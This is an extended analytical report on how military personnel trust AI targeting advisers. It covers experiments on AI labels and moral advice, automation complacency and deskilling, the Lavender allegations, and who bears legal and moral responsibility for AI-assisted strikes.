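AI labels made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of twelve videos, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared, and the trainee either clicked on the stranger to shoot or let the video finish.

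The order was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of videos, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some videos had no labels. The rest had boxes around objects, with labels that imitated the output of commercial recognition software and were correct in some videos and incorrect in others.

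Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions, and incorrect ones did not significantly worsen them. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues on the same experiments, concludes that such software has no significant influence in fairly simple situations where people feel confident in what they can see.

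The reported coefficients suggest that this confidence was often misplaced. If they come from an ordinary logistic model, as is usual in this kind of analysis, participants made the correct decision in about 93 percent of the sharper videos with a rifle but only about 29 percent of those with a camera, shooting the person in the rest. A correct label would have been very useful to them, but they don't seem to have used it. In the other series they were right about 95 percent of the time, so the labels could not have improved their decisions much.

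Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely. People may also prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar tool even when they believe the tool is accurate. A further possibility is that the labels gave the wrong kind of information. A box marked "camera" identifies what the stranger is holding, but it isn't an instruction not to shoot, and the gunner may have been reacting to the way the stranger moved.

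The experiment makes a very large effect of labels unlikely, but with 81 participants it could have missed a modest one. For the sharper rifle-and-camera videos, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised or lowered the chance of a correct decision by about ten percentage points when that chance was near 50 percent. An army would care a great deal about a ten-point change in how often its gunners shoot people holding cameras.

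### Advice about right and wrong

An AI adviser may also influence what an officer thinks she ought to do. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), studied this with 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. Forty-one of them worked with a robot that had a humanlike face, and the other 21 worked with a person. Both advisers helped with intelligence, target checks and threat analysis.

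At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about 6 million deaths. At the other, all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with about 4 million deaths. The options in between divided the deaths more evenly.

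Each cadet chose an option and then received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets then changed their choice. The robot and the human were about equally influential: 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the expense of more total deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

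This is a large effect for a single written recommendation, but we can't say whether it shows too much trust. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so a cadet who changes her mind may be deferring to the adviser or responding to a consideration she had overlooked. If the adviser points out that one option saves two million lives, she has a good reason to reconsider, whoever the adviser is.

The cadets' explanations mostly support the second reading. The cadets wrote about numbers of deaths, the innocence of civilians and the risks that soldiers accept, and they said they were simply deferring to the adviser in at most 8 percent of the explanations at either stage. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people often don't know what changed their minds, and it is a little suspicious that so many found good reasons for one answer and, a few minutes later,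 for the opposite one.

The design leaves other explanations open. No group reconsidered its choice without receiving advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that they should. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. The second matched most cadets' initial leaning, which probably explains part of the swing back. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at first, and only one was less so.

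Researchers can test for over-trust more cleanly by having a machine disagree with people at random, so that its disagreement contains no information. People who do better than chance on their own will then, on average, make their answers worse by reversing them. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied reversals after this kind of random disagreement, and Tossell and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that artificial agents can shift people's judgements and behaviour. The wrong advice in the aircraft experiments was also random, and the cadets mostly resisted it. They could check it against wing shapes, but there is no similar reference for deciding how many soldiers a civilian is worth.

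### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Other researchers ask service members which systems they would be willing to use. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of the US military was a *conjoint experiment*, in which people see descriptions with randomly combined features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their opinion. According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and an earlier one of cadets show that people in some military samples trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a similar survey experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI, including how soldiers would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

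An army can use these studies to learn which safeguards would make a system more acceptable to the people who have to use it. But they are poor evidence of whether people trust AI advice too much or too little, because participants don't have to decide whether a particular piece of advice is right.

The West Point results show that attitudes to AI can be a poor guide to behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but were much less likely to follow its wrong advice. Within the two groups, views of AI did not significantly predict who would be misled. Cadets found AI exciting and useful, but were more worried than the public that it was dangerous. They were also less inclined to believe it was more accurate than people, and this attitude may matter most when the AI contradicts a person's own judgement.

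In a controlled study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) also found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. An observer could easily mistake their reluctance for a sign that the tool wasn't helping. People who rated themselves as non-experts were more willing to accept the AI's recommendations when it presented them differently each time, though varied presentation is not a good reason to accept a recommendation.

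### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Participants | Decision | Response to AI advice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Changed answers most often with a little AI background (25%) | Average participant barely beat chance; counts good and bad changes alike |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 young members of the public | Friendly or enemy aircraft | When advice was wrong, followed it 8.3% (cadets) and 18.2% (public) of the time | Surveys three years apart; cadets better at the task |
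| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Approved less readily than on human advice; more detail closed the gap | Compares trust in AI with trust in people, not with accuracy |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect of labels | Small sample; participants knew labels could be wrong |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Soldiers' lives or civilians' lives | 30 changed their choice, with robot and human advisers about equally influential | No right answer; no group without advice |

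Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people think they can see the answer for themselves. The Australian gunners could see the stranger and ignored the labels. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after receiving the AI's advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. Half of the cadets given the moral dilemma, who had nothing to look at, changed their answers.

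People's trust in AI advice depends on how confident they are in their own judgment, even when that judgment is wrong. The gunners who shot at cameras, for example, could have used help. An analyst looking at a clear image of the vehicle by the road may ignore an AI's correct label, yet accept its summary of forty intelligence reports without much thought because she has no first impression to defend. This would mean that soldiers trust AI too little where its advice is easiest to check and too much where they can't check it at all, but no one has tested both cases on the same people.

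It probably also matters whether people form an opinion before they see the advice. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, and the system then reminded them of that answer, which gave them something to stick to. In Maven, the yellow outline can be on the screen before the analyst has formed an opinion, so these experiments may understate how much she would rely on the outline.

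Small differences in wording had surprisingly large effects. One sentence about extensive testing nearly doubled how often West Point cadets changed their answers, and the Australians may have ignored the labels because they were warned that the labels could be wrong. In the full survey of 9,000 people, participants preferred a human adviser to an AI when both were well tested but preferred the AI when both were still being tested, apparently because they expected an untrained analyst to be worse than unfinished software. An armed force could use this effect by telling operators truthfully how well a system has performed, but a seller's exaggerated claims would probably influence operators just as much.

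These experiments provide little evidence on whether time pressure causes over-trust, as is often claimed. The harder aircraft rounds both shortened the time and hid features, so we can't tell which change made people revise their answers more often. Even ten seconds is a long time to compare wing tips when you have nothing else to do. An analyst with three minutes for a target faces a different kind of pressure when two colleagues are talking to her and another forty targets are waiting.

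The stakes in an experiment are also mostly imaginary. West Point offered bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course for completing the survey, and the gunners in Canberra shot at volunteers in a video. It isn't clear whether real stakes would make people trust the AI more or less. Officers who fear killing civilians might be more cautious about the AI, as the Israeli results suggest, but if they fear letting a missile through, they might be less willing to overrule a warning.

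### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments followed people using an AI adviser in real operations for months and then checked their decisions against what the targets turned out to be. The experiment with three months of teamwork before the moral dilemma comes closest, but the teamwork took place in a simulation, and the researchers measured the effect of advice only at the end. Since every cadet had the same three months, we can't tell whether familiarity with the adviser made them easier or harder to influence.

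The experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which an operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Most of the participants whose rank we know were students. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. A colonel with twenty years' experience would probably be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but also more attached to her own opinion.

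None of these studies measured whether questioning an AI in ordinary language makes an operator more accurate. Participants received the advice as a line of text, a label on a video, a target report or a written recommendation. Findings on persuasion by chatbots suggest that a conversational adviser could be considerably harder to resist than a label, though being able to ask it difficult questions might make it easier for soldiers to resist.

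Finally, the AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. Participants also used it for only ten rounds, which is too few for anyone to become complacent.

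## Why do people stop checking an adviser that is usually right?

People can become complacent about an automated aid within half an hour. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid watched for malfunctions, and the researchers measured how often they noticed that the aid had missed one. The aid's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant aid were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose aid varied.

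Some of the aids whose reliability stayed constant were poor ones, so the danger may come partly from unchanging behaviour, which gives the operator no prompt to check. Participants also noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the aid was. When they had three tasks, they seem to have neglected the one the aid appeared to be handling.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, although researchers had mostly attributed over-reliance to multitasking. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's answer was hard to check. An analyst who must identify a vehicle and explain its presence is doing something much closer to diagnosis than to monitoring, so relieving her of other duties may not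 be enough to prevent over-reliance. The evidence is patchy, though, since few of the 40 studies tested whether people with the aid made significantly more errors than people without it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), another review, found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### How checking fades

Suppose an analyst takes three minutes to fully check one recommendation, and the check always reveals any error. She can check 20 recommendations an hour. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, she finds about two errors an hour, and checking is obviously worthwhile. If it is right 99.5 percent of the time, she finds about one error every ten hours, so in most shifts she would find one error or none.

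She will probably start glancing at the recommendations instead of checking them fully. A glance misses some errors that a full check would catch, so she finds even fewer, and the adviser appears to have improved. Her impression of its reliability now depends partly on how carefully she checks, and nothing will correct it unless someone else finds out what the vehicles were.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that the first failure after a run of correct advice reduced people's accuracy more when the advice was wrong than when it was missing. This offers little reassurance, because operators cannot always tell when advice is missing. On a screen like Maven's, a launcher that the software has overlooked looks the same as an empty patch of forest.

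The analyst's workload and tiredness add to the problem. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medical AI, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions are common in a wartime headquarters.

People who rely too much on an aid can still do better with it than without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. But when the alerts were right, participants made far fewer prescribing errors. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to over-reliance. The researchers had not expected this, and it fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's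 view that mental load is a large part of the cause.

### Can a better adviser make the results worse?

As an adviser improves, reviewers check it less carefully, and its remaining errors tend to become harder to catch. Engineers fix the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that survive are disproportionately those that people overlook.

Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so errors get through in 2 percent of cases. An improved version is wrong in only 3 percent of cases, but the reviewer has relaxed and now catches 20 percent of the errors, so errors get through in 2.4 percent of cases. The team makes slightly more mistakes than before, even though the adviser makes less than a third as many.

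A better adviser gives worse results only if checking declines a lot. In the example, the reviewer's catch rate would have to fall below a third. If an adviser is wrong in 1 percent of cases, at most 1 percent of the final decisions will be wrong even if nobody checks anything, provided the reviewer doesn't overrule correct advice. Complacency therefore does fairly little harm to average accuracy when the adviser is good enough and conditions are stable.

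Conditions change in war. If the enemy starts disguising launchers and the adviser's error rate jumps from 3 to 30 percent, a reviewer who still catches 80 percent of errors lets through bad advice in 6 percent of cases, while one who catches 20 percent lets it through in 24 percent. The second reviewer may also be slow to notice the change, since she would have noticed it by checking.

How much of the task the machine does also matters. According to a NASA presentation, automating more of a task brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. By this reasoning, an officer who receives a finished plan is less able to notice a mistake than one who receives labelled images and has to draw up the plan herself.

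Sometimes it is best for people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told not to touch the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But few targeting decisions are like a catapult launch, which is much the same each time and which everyone on deck can see succeed or fail.

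### What can an analyst check in a minute?

Suppose one reviewer receives 60 recommendations an hour, which gives her a minute for each. The times below are illustrative.

| Check | Time | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the full-size image | 20 seconds | The vehicle is plainly a crane |
| Compare the location with the no-strike list | 15 seconds | A listed hospital is next door |
| Look up the dates of the image and map | 10 seconds | The map is eight years old |
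| Read the two reports the AI cites | 2 minutes | Both come from the same informant |
| Search for reports the AI left out | 10 minutes | A construction firm is working nearby |
| Obtain a new image | 30 minutes | The vehicle has changed or gone |

She can do the first three checks, which leaves her 15 seconds to decide. These checks are worth doing, but they mostly compare the recommendation with data the system already has. If she discovers that the map is old, she has no time to find out what has been built since. Outdated information of this kind probably led to the strike on the school in Minab.

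She could instead check a few recommendations properly. At five minutes each, she would get through 12 of the 60 in an hour and approve the other 48 without checking them. If 3 of the 60 were wrong and she chose her 12 at random, she would miss all three errors about half the time. When that happened, she would have seen 12 correct recommendations in a row and would trust the adviser a little more.

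Sixty an hour is not extreme. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) mentions a 2025 goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people, like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, shared that work equally, each person would make 50 decisions an hour, with 72 seconds for each.

Checking a summary takes time, and it also requires the reports behind it, which an analyst may not have access to. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, note that commanders at different levels may have different amounts of data and different AI agents to analyse it. A reviewer who can see only the AI's conclusion can judge whether it sounds plausible, but fluent software can sound plausible even when it is wrong.

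Checking can also hurt the analyst who does it. If she approves a wrong target, part of the blame falls on the software, the people who bought it and everyone else who approved the strike. But she alone is blamed for the delay if she asks for another image of a launcher and it fires while she waits. Her commander can count how many targets she handled in a shift, while the errors she prevented may never be recorded. So even an analyst who is quite unsure about the AI can conclude that accepting its advice is safer for her career.

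The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had started out sceptical, which fits this account of how checking fades. But we can't tell from his story whether he had come to trust the machine, had no way to check it, or felt pressed to keep up. Manson puts much of the blame on speed. According to GZERO Media's summary of her argument, commanders still make the final call, but the process behind it moves so fast that they are losing the ability to verify.

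### Patriot and Vincennes

The details of two American air-defence disasters only partly fit the contrast that writers on automation often draw between them, in which crews trusted the machine too much in one and too little in the other. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the systems involved, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input while a person supervises, but the Army and Navy had very different habits in using them.

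The three Patriot deaths came during the invasion of Iraq, when units misclassified two coalition aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system and blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War.

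Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft, though some accounts emphasize crews leaving the system in its automatic settings. The Patriot crews seem to have acquired much of their trust from doctrine and training, whereas people in the flight simulator relaxed after watching the aid for themselves. An army could therefore make its analysts over-trust an AI adviser before they have used it.

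The USS Vincennes had been warned of a possible attack that weekend and was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down the airliner. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They say the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Kahn's later paper with Horowitz and Samotin describes the crew as rejecting the identification, which is a different failure because people can reject advice only if they have taken it in.

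It is also unclear how much advice Aegis gave. The system can identify aircraft automatically, but in manual mode a sailor identifies an aircraft from its course, speed and transponder signals. If the crew were working manually, they misread data rather than overruling a recommendation. To show that the Navy was sceptical of its own equipment, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a training manual warning that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the disaster, so it can't show what the crew had learned.

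The Vincennes incident is therefore weak evidence that people distrust machines. It is better evidence that a frightened crew can misread a correct display, and such misreading is a problem for any plan that depends on an officer noticing an AI's warning during a battle.

### Twenty seconds for a name

Lavender, an Israeli system that compiled data on people for targeting in Gaza, is the best-known case of fast approval with an AI adviser. Ringquist and Thompson recount allegations that intelligence officers made to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian news organisation. According to these allegations, by late 2023 officers were treating the system's output as recommendations for lethal strikes and deciding within 20 seconds, mainly by checking that the person was male. Lavender's list held an estimated 37,000 people, and the process reputedly had an error rate of 10 percent.

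The Israeli military denied this account in 2024, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Ringquist and Thompson caution that accusations about these systems often overgeneralise and are unclear about how far the software merely supports human decisions. The public cannot settle the dispute without records of how long officers took and what they looked at.

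If the allegations are accurate, the review could not have caught many of the software's mistakes. An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly included. Checking that each person was male would remove the women from that group but leave every man the software had mistaken for a militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked every name in about 206 hours.

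Complacency may be the wrong word for this, however, because the officers apparently knew roughly how often the system was wrong. If they knew at the time, the short check reflected a decision to accept that error rate, and a more attentive reviewer under the same orders would have changed little.

In September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn similarly argues that requiring a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security", but she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to manage the risk because they control how their people train and work.

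### Losing the skill to disagree

An operator who rarely does a task by hand may get worse at it. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane and did not recover. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a concern after the crash that automation was eroding pilots' skills by leaving them so few difficult situations to handle themselves. But the crew also faced many confusing warnings, so this accident can't show how much lost skill mattered.

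Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is a bad sign for any profession that expects its members to catch an AI's mistakes.

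If the analyst lost skill, she would also have reason to defer to the AI more often. In the earlier example with independent errors, the AI was right in about 56 percent of its disagreements with her. If her accuracy slips from 85 to 75 percent, that figure rises to about 71 percent. She now has a better reason to follow the AI, so she gets less practice, and her accuracy may slip further. Each step is sensible given the one before, but by the end she can't check the AI well or fill in for it well if jamming cuts the connection.

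### Does moral judgement need practice too?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people can lose the ability to make ethical judgements in much the same way, through lack of practice. She calls this *moral deskilling*. Ringquist and Thompson apply the idea to AI advisers using Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. Aristotle called the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, and to act well on it, *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Rules can't replace it, because no rule lists in advance everything that might matter.

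On this view, an officer who accepts a thousand recommendations without reflection forms a habit of deferring, just as she would form a habit of deliberating if she thought each one through. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that an AI could weaken commanders' judgement even as it improves their decisions. The harm would appear later, when a commander faces a case the AI handles badly or has to decide without it.

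Their argument is plausible but untested. They decline to say whether Israeli commanders lost moral skill, and such a loss seems hard to measure because officers disagree about the right answer in the cases that would best test it. Practice can also teach the wrong thing. Aristotle's reasoning implies that an officer who spends years approving careless strikes without an AI adviser becomes careless, and that an adviser that kept pointing out the civilians she had overlooked might improve her.

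Kahn argues that, ideally, handing technical detail to a machine lets people spend more time on higher-level choices, including whether an attack complies with the law. Drawing boxes around vehicles does little to develop an analyst's practical wisdom. If software draws them and she uses the time to ask who else is on the road, she exercises her moral judgement more than before.

Whether this happens depends on what the armed force does with the time it saves. Suppose a unit has 100 working hours and ten targets, and spends 97 of those hours assembling data, as Drew Cukor's people did before Maven. That leaves 18 minutes of analysis per target. Software then cuts the assembling to 47 hours, which leaves 53 for analysis. Each target gets more than five hours if the unit still has ten, but only a little over three minutes, about a sixth of the original time, if it now has 1,000. The reported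 fivefold rise in Maven's daily targets suggests that commanders have wanted to use at least part of the saved time for more targets.

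## Who is accountable when an AI's advice shapes a lethal decision?

Suppose an AI labels a vehicle by the road a launcher, an analyst confirms the label, her commander approves the strike, and the missile kills the driver of what was actually a crane. Both of their names are in the log, but that alone doesn't make either of them blameworthy. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who thought that people act involuntarily when somebody forces them or when they act through ignorance. An AI adviser can reduce a person's control and knowledge even when she still has to sign off on the decision.

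### Control and knowledge

A commander who must approve every missile strike controls whether each one goes ahead, but he may have much less control over whether it hits the right target. Suppose he receives 60 recommendations in an hour, his superiors expect him to clear the list, and refusing a strike requires a written reason while approving it takes one click. He won't be able to examine every recommendation before deciding.

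His knowledge is weaker still. He knows he is approving a strike on something the software has labeled a launcher, but he doesn't know that it is a crane, and he may have no way to learn that the software based the label on the trees around it.

Ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, because he never read the journal article that would have warned him. He does what he thinks is best at the bedside, so if we blame him, it is largely for the earlier failure, which Smith calls a "benighting act" because it left him ignorant. A commander who never asked how the software performs in snow is in much the same position. If he asked and the testers misled him, the benighting act was theirs. Complacency is also a weak excuse for an analyst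 who knows she has stopped checking the software's output, unless her orders left her no time to check.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can't always fairly blame someone for harm involving a machine that learns. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote or can foresee, so blaming either of them seems unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible because a machine helped cause them.

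Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers about its limits, and they could not foresee every choice made by a system designed to choose for itself. The commander sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. The machine can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

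This argument doesn't apply directly to an AI adviser. Sparrow excuses the commander because the weapon chose the target, whereas an adviser's choice has no effect until a person adopts it. Unpredictability also matters less when someone sees the output before acting on it. We can often judge what a stranger tells us even if we couldn't have predicted it.

The commander has to be able to judge the advice, though, and he often can't in the time available. If an intelligence officer calls the crane a launcher without opening the image, we can blame her for carelessness, but the commander who trusted her good record has done little wrong. If software makes the same mistake, the commander's share of the blame hardly changes, because he still relied on a source with a good record. But there is no longer a careless officer, and perhaps nobody was careless in building or testing the software. So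 if advice creates a responsibility gap, the missing blame is probably the share a human adviser would have borne.

Human advisers also make honest mistakes that kill people, and few people think those deaths make every war unjust. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that regulators can set a tolerable failure rate for a military machine, as they do for other engineered products, and that a death within that rate may be nobody's fault. This is a reasonable reply to Sparrow, but it works only if someone has measured the failure rate and can defend it.

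### Who chose to rely on it?

One reply to the responsibility gap is that the commander chose to rely on the AI and is responsible for that choice. This is convincing when he had an alternative. A commander who has trained staff available but uses an untested chatbot to pick targets can't blame the chatbot. But many officers don't choose their software. An analyst whose headquarters runs on Maven can't practically refuse to use it, and much of the choice therefore belongs to whoever ordered its adoption.

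That leads to a second reply, which spreads the blame to designers and procurers. Suppose an armed force knows that its system will lead to one wrongful strike in every 500 and uses it for 13,000 strikes, the number Harper reported for the Iran campaign. The officials who accepted that rate have accepted about 26 wrongful strikes, although they can't know in advance where. They should be able to explain why 26 was acceptable, and they are more answerable for the total than any analyst is for her part in one of them. (The rate is illustrative.)

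Spreading the blame is dangerous because when hundreds of people contribute to a decision, each can say that her own part was small. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. But each person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because more people share it. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is responsible for the wreck.

A third reply is that the gap predates AI and comes mostly from a lack of evidence and will. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, reasoning that an unintentional error was not a war crime. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Many people were involved in both decisions,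 and officials did not blame an AI for either.

These cases are good evidence that removing AI wouldn't guarantee accountability, but AI could still affect it. An AI adviser could make it easier to assign blame, since software can record exactly what it displayed and when, while a human adviser's reasons may survive only in her memory. It could also give everyone involved another way to deflect blame.

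### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. The person blamed is usually whoever was nearest when things went wrong, even if she had little control over what happened.

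One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. It meant only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Many accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but the panel had misled them.

The person in the crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

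An analyst who has 72 seconds for each target could easily be in the same position. Her approval is recorded with her name and the time, so an investigator will find it first. The meeting where somebody decided how many targets her cell should handle in an hour may have left no record. A fair investigator would ask what she could have discovered with the time and information she had. If no check available to her would have revealed the error, most of the blame belongs to people who acted earlier.

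### What does the law ask of a commander?

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, not on software. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. They must presume that a school or other normally civilian building has no military use if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab school strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law that applies to the war with Iran.

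Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In 1948, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though mistakenly, believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Half a century later, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander standard. The requirement to make reasonable use of information matters most for AI, because under it a commander can't plead ignorance of something he could easily have looked up.

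Breaking the rule on precautions can be a war crime only if the person had a guilty state of mind, which Human Rights Watch describes as acting deliberately or recklessly. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial risk without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. The International Criminal Court is generally stricter, and in 2009 one of its chambers held that recklessness does not meet the court's usual standard.

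Testing an AI can therefore make an officer who relies on it more culpable. An officer who believes the system is almost never wrong may be negligent to rely on it. But if she has read a report saying it is wrong one time in ten, she knows about the risk, and relying on it without further checks starts to look reckless. An army that wanted to protect its officers from prosecution might prefer them not to know the error rate, which is a good reason for the law to punish deliberate ignorance.

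Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But software can't commit a crime, and if every person in the chain was merely careless, there may be no war crime for the commander to have prevented. A strike could kill a hundred people because of a dozen small failures, and perhaps no one would be criminally liable.

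The state remains responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, and Human Rights Watch points out that it owes full reparation for violations. In principle, then, the state can always be held accountable, but victims may have no court where they can enforce its duty of reparation. After the Vincennes disaster, relatives of the airliner's victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims over combat activities, and it extended this protection to the companies. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

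### Can it be unreasonable to follow the adviser, or to ignore it?

A good test record makes relying on an AI more reasonable, but only for the kind of question the testers asked. Suppose software correctly matches 98 percent of buildings to their entries in a target database. A commander could reasonably trust it to match buildings to entries, but shouldn't treat a match as evidence that the entry is still true, because even perfect matching software would match a barracks that had since become a clinic to its old entry.

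Ignoring an AI can be unreasonable too, but it matters whether the AI recommended a strike or warned of a risk to civilians. If it recommends striking a launcher and the commander declines, he has broken no rule about protecting civilians, though he may have to explain himself to his superiors if the launcher fires. If it warns that a building may be a school and he strikes without looking into it, the warning is evidence that he knew about the risk, even if the AI's warnings are usually wrong. When one warning in ten is correct and a check takes ten minutes, he would struggle to argue that checking was not feasible, unless the target was about to fire or escape.

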